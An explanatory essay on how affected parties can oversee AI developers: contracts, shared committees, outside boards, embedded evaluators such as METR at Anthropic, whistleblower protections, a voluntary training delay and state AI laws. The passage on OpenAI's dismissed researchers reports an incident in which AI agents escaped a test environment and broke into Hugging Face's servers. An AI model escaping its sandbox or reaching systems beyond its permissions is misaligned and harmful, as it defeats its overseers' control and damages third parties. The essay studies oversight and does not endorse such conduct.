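There may also be more than one developer. Suppose the company that sold the benefits agency its screening tool built it on a general-purpose model from a much larger AI company. In March the tool starts misreading payslips, and the caseworkers can show from their logs that errors have doubled. The agency complains to the seller, which hasn't changed anything since January. But the large company had updated its model, which made it better at most tasks but worse at reading payslips. Only the large company can find out why the errors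 increased, and it may never have heard of the agency.

### What a purchase contract can pass on

The agency has to sign a contract with the seller anyway, so this is the cheapest way to reach a developer. The contract could require the seller to:

- give the committee test results for each group of applicants
- announce every update in advance, including updates to any model underneath the tool
- keep the previous version available for an agreed period
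- report faults that other customers have found

The last item is easy to forget, but if another city had noticed the payslip problem two weeks earlier, a warning could have prevented most of the errors.

Amsterdam wrote standard terms for buying algorithmic systems that later became the basis for model clauses for public buyers across the European Union. Amsterdam's terms deal with much of the argument about trade secrets by separating information about how the supplier designed a system, such as its choice of data, from technical details such as source code, which the supplier can reserve for an audit.

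A contract has two weaknesses, however. First, only the agency can normally enforce it, and the agency's managers may not want a dispute with a supplier they depend on. The contract could partly solve this by requiring the seller to send its notices directly to the committee. Second, the seller has little bargaining power with the large AI company. It can't pass on information that the company hasn't promised to give it, and the company has little reason to negotiate. If the seller pays $200,000 a year to a company with annual revenue of $20 billion (both figures are invented), losing the account would cost the company about five minutes' revenue.

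### A developer's seat, or one committee for many customers

The agency could instead invite the developer onto its committee. An engineer who attended could say at once whether an update had changed the part of the tool that reads payslips. But a developer with 2,000 customers would have to attend 8,000 meetings a year if each customer's committee met quarterly. The people it hired to do that would probably be account managers, who know more about the product's selling points than its training data. Giving the developer a vote would also upset the balance between the agency's managers and the other members. It would be better to give the developer no vote but require it to answer written questions by a deadline.

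A sector-wide committee is more promising. All the agencies that use the same tool could share one, with seats for their managers, their caseworkers and groups that represent applicants. The developer would then have to answer a single committee, and could lose far more than one account by ignoring it. A national claimants' organisation could also fill one seat much more easily than 200.

Pooling records across agencies would help too. A small town's agency might make only 100 decisions a day. If 5% of its applicants belong to a group for which the tool makes more errors, the agency would need 228 working days to see 1,140 of them, the number needed to distinguish a 4% error rate from 2%. Forty such agencies pooling their records would need less than six days, provided they all used the same version of the tool and agreed on what counts as an error.

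The agencies would have to act together, for example by refusing to renew their contracts until the developer agreed to report updates. Competition law may restrict what they agree on, especially prices, so the committee should stick to safety. A shared committee would also be further from the casework than a local one and would depend on local members to report problems. Alaska's citizens' council is a good model because it is backed by both a contract with the company it watches and a federal law. A state could similarly require any developer that sells screening tools to public agencies to fund a shared committee and answer its questions.

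### Meta's and Axon's boards

A body at the developer would be closest to the decisions. Two technology companies have tried outside boards, although neither board was a joint committee.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, funds an Oversight Board that began taking cases in 2020. Users can appeal to it when Meta removes a post or leaves one up. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on that post unless doing so would break the law. Meta can reject the board's advice on general policy but must respond publicly. The money comes from a trust that Meta can't revoke, which protects the board better than an annual grant would.

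The advice has sometimes changed how Meta handles AI. In February 2024 the board criticised Meta's policy on manipulated media after reviewing an altered video of President Biden. Two months later Meta announced that it would label far more AI-generated material. But in January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the company for making the changes hastily. A similar board at the benefits agency could make managers reopen one applicant's case without changing the threshold that caused the error.

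Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The next year, Axon followed the board's advice not to put facial recognition on body cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine members, most of the board, resigned, and Axon paused the project.

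The resignations seem to have had more effect than the vote, probably because they were embarrassing. But members can resign only once, and those most willing to object are likely to leave first. The people police might use the drones on had no seats.

### Oversight inside AI developers now

Many AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had the highest score, at 34%.

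Independent oversight was largely missing. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive post similar to a chief risk officer. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who could make or veto the decision. Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a company may do more or less than it has written down, but a committee can't hold it to commitments it hasn't made. The researchers also work for SaferAI, whose staff helped write the standard they used.

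Some developers have since given outsiders internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six people and that the company can't veto their conclusions. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

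METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

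METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The public could see little of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a better reason than most, since the assessment was about how to speed up AI research, but it would not justify hiding how often a screening tool is wrong.

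Access still made a difference. Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up at less than twofold, while the private version expressed less certainty. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. The public would not have learned of this disagreement from Anthropic's own report.

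METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. An AI committee at any deployer could easily adopt this rule, which would let a company keep its secrets but not pretend that it had shown everything.

These evaluators have the information and expertise that a joint committee needs, but they don't represent affected parties, and nothing in the published terms lets them stop a model. Their expertise also has limits. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an advanced AI system might escape human control, so auditors have no standard to audit against. She wants companies to publish the evidence so that others can help develop a standard. A benefits agency's decisions are easier to check, because caseworkers can review a sample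 and count the mistakes.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An outside body also depends on what the developer's staff feel able to tell it. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no more specific reason.

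The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The researchers' letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with people at other companies. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

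Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a product safer. An outsider can't tell without seeing the messages and the policy. But other employees can become more cautious without knowing who was right. The three said they feared the company's communications about the case had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI has several committees. The fired safety researchers addressed their letter to its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). But they had no one independent who could examine the evidence and reinstate them if they were right. In Ontario, a worker dismissed for raising a hazard can take the case to a labour board.

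California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, protects employees who assess critical safety risks when they report serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers or colleagues with the authority to investigate. That list doesn't include outside evaluators, so the researchers' communications with METR might not be protected even if their account is correct. Legislators could add evaluators whom the company has appointed. Developers could also agree with evaluators in writing on what staff may discuss, and let a neutral person settle doubtful cases before anyone loses a job.

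### A delay that only Anthropic could order

Stopping a developer is harder still. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. Anthropic delayed it by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if necessary.

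This shows that a leading developer can stop for safety reasons without an accident prompting it. But the company chose the date, the length and the conditions for starting again. METR's evaluators, Anthropic's customers and the people its models affect couldn't have ordered the delay, and they couldn't extend it if they thought the security work was unfinished.

People disagree about whether such a delay is enough. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) writes that Amodei's essay is a step in the right direction but doesn't go far enough.

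Competition can also limit what one company's delay achieves. Suppose a company would have developed a dangerous capability four weeks before its nearest rival. If it waits six weeks, the capability arrives only four weeks later, because the rival develops it first. If the company was already behind, its delay doesn't postpone the capability at all. A company can still use the extra time to make its own model safer, which matters if that model would have caused the harm.

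A joint body could make decisions about when to start a training run less dependent on one company's judgement. The developer would publish its conditions for starting a run, and outside members would check whether it had met them. If the developer went ahead without meeting them, it would have to announce this and give reasons. This arrangement is much weaker than an Australian safety representative's power to stop work, but a developer might accept it, and it would make it harder for the developer to abandon a delay quietly.

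The outside members would need enough time. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new leading model for research on making future models more capable. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and evaluators with the same staffing could do less than a fifth of that work in 14 days.

### What the state laws offer

Because developers can change voluntary arrangements, legislators in several American states have begun writing requirements into law. The table shows three laws and one proposal.

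| Measure | Main requirement | Role for affected parties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Anyone can report an incident; some employees have protection |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | They can read the framework |
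| Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026 | Have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 | They may benefit from a second opinion |
| California's SB 813, proposed in 2025 | None; developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies | It would depend on who ran each body |

The three laws apply to large developers of the most advanced models. None appears to give affected parties a seat or a right to an answer. They mostly give the public access to documents, which are useful to a committee that already exists. For example, a hospital's committee could compare the framework a developer published with what the developer's sales staff had promised.

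SB 53 can also fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but the developer writes that framework. A company that says it "may consider" pausing can hardly break that commitment, so it risks less than one that promises to pause at a particular test score. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A law that set minimum contents for each promise would be less likely to penalise companies for being specific.

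Illinois's audits address part of this problem, because an outside auditor will check the developer's claims. But auditors usually examine whether a company has followed its own rules, and affected parties may think those rules are wrong. The law would give affected parties more influence if it required auditors to ask them and deployers which failures to look for.

SB 813 came closest to a joint body, at least in name. California's attorney general would have licensed private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to set standards and certify developers' models. In return, certified developers would have received some protection against lawsuits over harm. The bill stalled in 2025, the year California enacted SB 53.

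The bargain had an appeal for developers and could have brought more expertise into regulation than a state can easily hire. But affected people might have lost part of their right to sue in exchange for certification by a body they had no guaranteed influence over. If several certifiers had competed for developers' business, they would also have had a reason to be lenient.

Amodei now rejects this kind of exchange. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". Mowshowitz criticises much of Amodei's essay but agrees on this point. Lawsuits are slow, and someone has to be harmed first, but they are one of the few ways an affected person without a contract or a committee seat can force a developer to answer.

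*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes five elements for new legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. These would go well beyond the state laws, but none of them gives affected parties a seat.

### Who might capture the committee

A developer might also gain control of the body that oversees it. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry influences its regulator to serve the industry's interests. It doesn't require bribery, since overseers may come to rely on the company for money, information, friends or their next job.

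Gyges (2026) makes this objection to embedded evaluators in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties as close as some of these would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic could also take back any authority METR has over it.

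The point about authority seems right, and it applies to every voluntary arrangement in this field. The point about friendships is more difficult. Few people understand these models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do have worked together. Excluding everyone with a friend at an AI company might leave evaluators whom the company could easily mislead. METR published its disagreement with Anthropic, which is some evidence of independence, but a captured evaluator might also disagree on small matters.

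An evaluator's funding is easier to separate from the developer. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, although it used free access to the company's models. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for similar work, but Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to want customers to trust the technology. A levy on all large developers, paid into a fund that none of them controls, would remove an evaluator's direct dependence on one client.

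*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) recommends involving a broad range of people in AI policy to avoid capture. This should help, because a company would have to win over unions, patients' groups and academics as well as a few officials. But having many members won't protect a committee if the company chooses them or decides what they see. Members who know little about the technology may also be easier to persuade, unless they have their own expert.

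A developer's employees know the most about its models, and a safety committee would normally give them half the seats. But AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares, so a delay that protects the public may cost employees money. Anthropic says that its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, a standard many employees wouldn't meet. Employees should have seats on a developer's committee because of what they know, but someone else has to represent the public.

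Capture can also happen through the rules themselves. A large company can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a small rival can, so it may gain from a law that requires them. Amodei notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. The risk of favoring large companies is a reason to apply the most expensive duties only to the largest developers, as the state laws do. It isn't a good reason to have no duties, because most developers would benefit even more from that.

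### When everyone is an affected party

Choosing representatives is even harder if the danger is a catastrophe, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. Applicants to one agency form a group, even if they are difficult to organise. But a catastrophe could affect anyone, so no union or advocacy group has a special claim to the seats, and an elected government has a better claim to speak for everyone.

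A regulator has practical advantages too. It can see information that would be dangerous to share with a lay committee, and it can order one company or every developer in its country to stop. A committee at one company can't stop rivals, who may overtake the company if it stops alone, and the committee's members will know this when they vote.

Even a national regulator may not be enough. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would require slowing development for many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Someone who expects the technical problems to be solved sooner would see less need for cooperation from other countries. But on either view, a joint committee is the wrong body to decide how fast the whole industry should move.

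A committee of safety staff could still help a regulator find out what is happening at a company. Like Ontario's inspectorate, an AI regulator will probably have too few people to watch every developer closely. A committee with protected access to the regulator might notice a skipped test months before an annual audit would. It would need the right to send its concerns outside the company without management's permission, which was roughly the issue at OpenAI.

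The argument for a regulator also covers only part of the harm from AI. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A benefits tool could wrongly reject thousands of applicants without coming near those thresholds, and the company that sells it would probably be too small for the law to cover.
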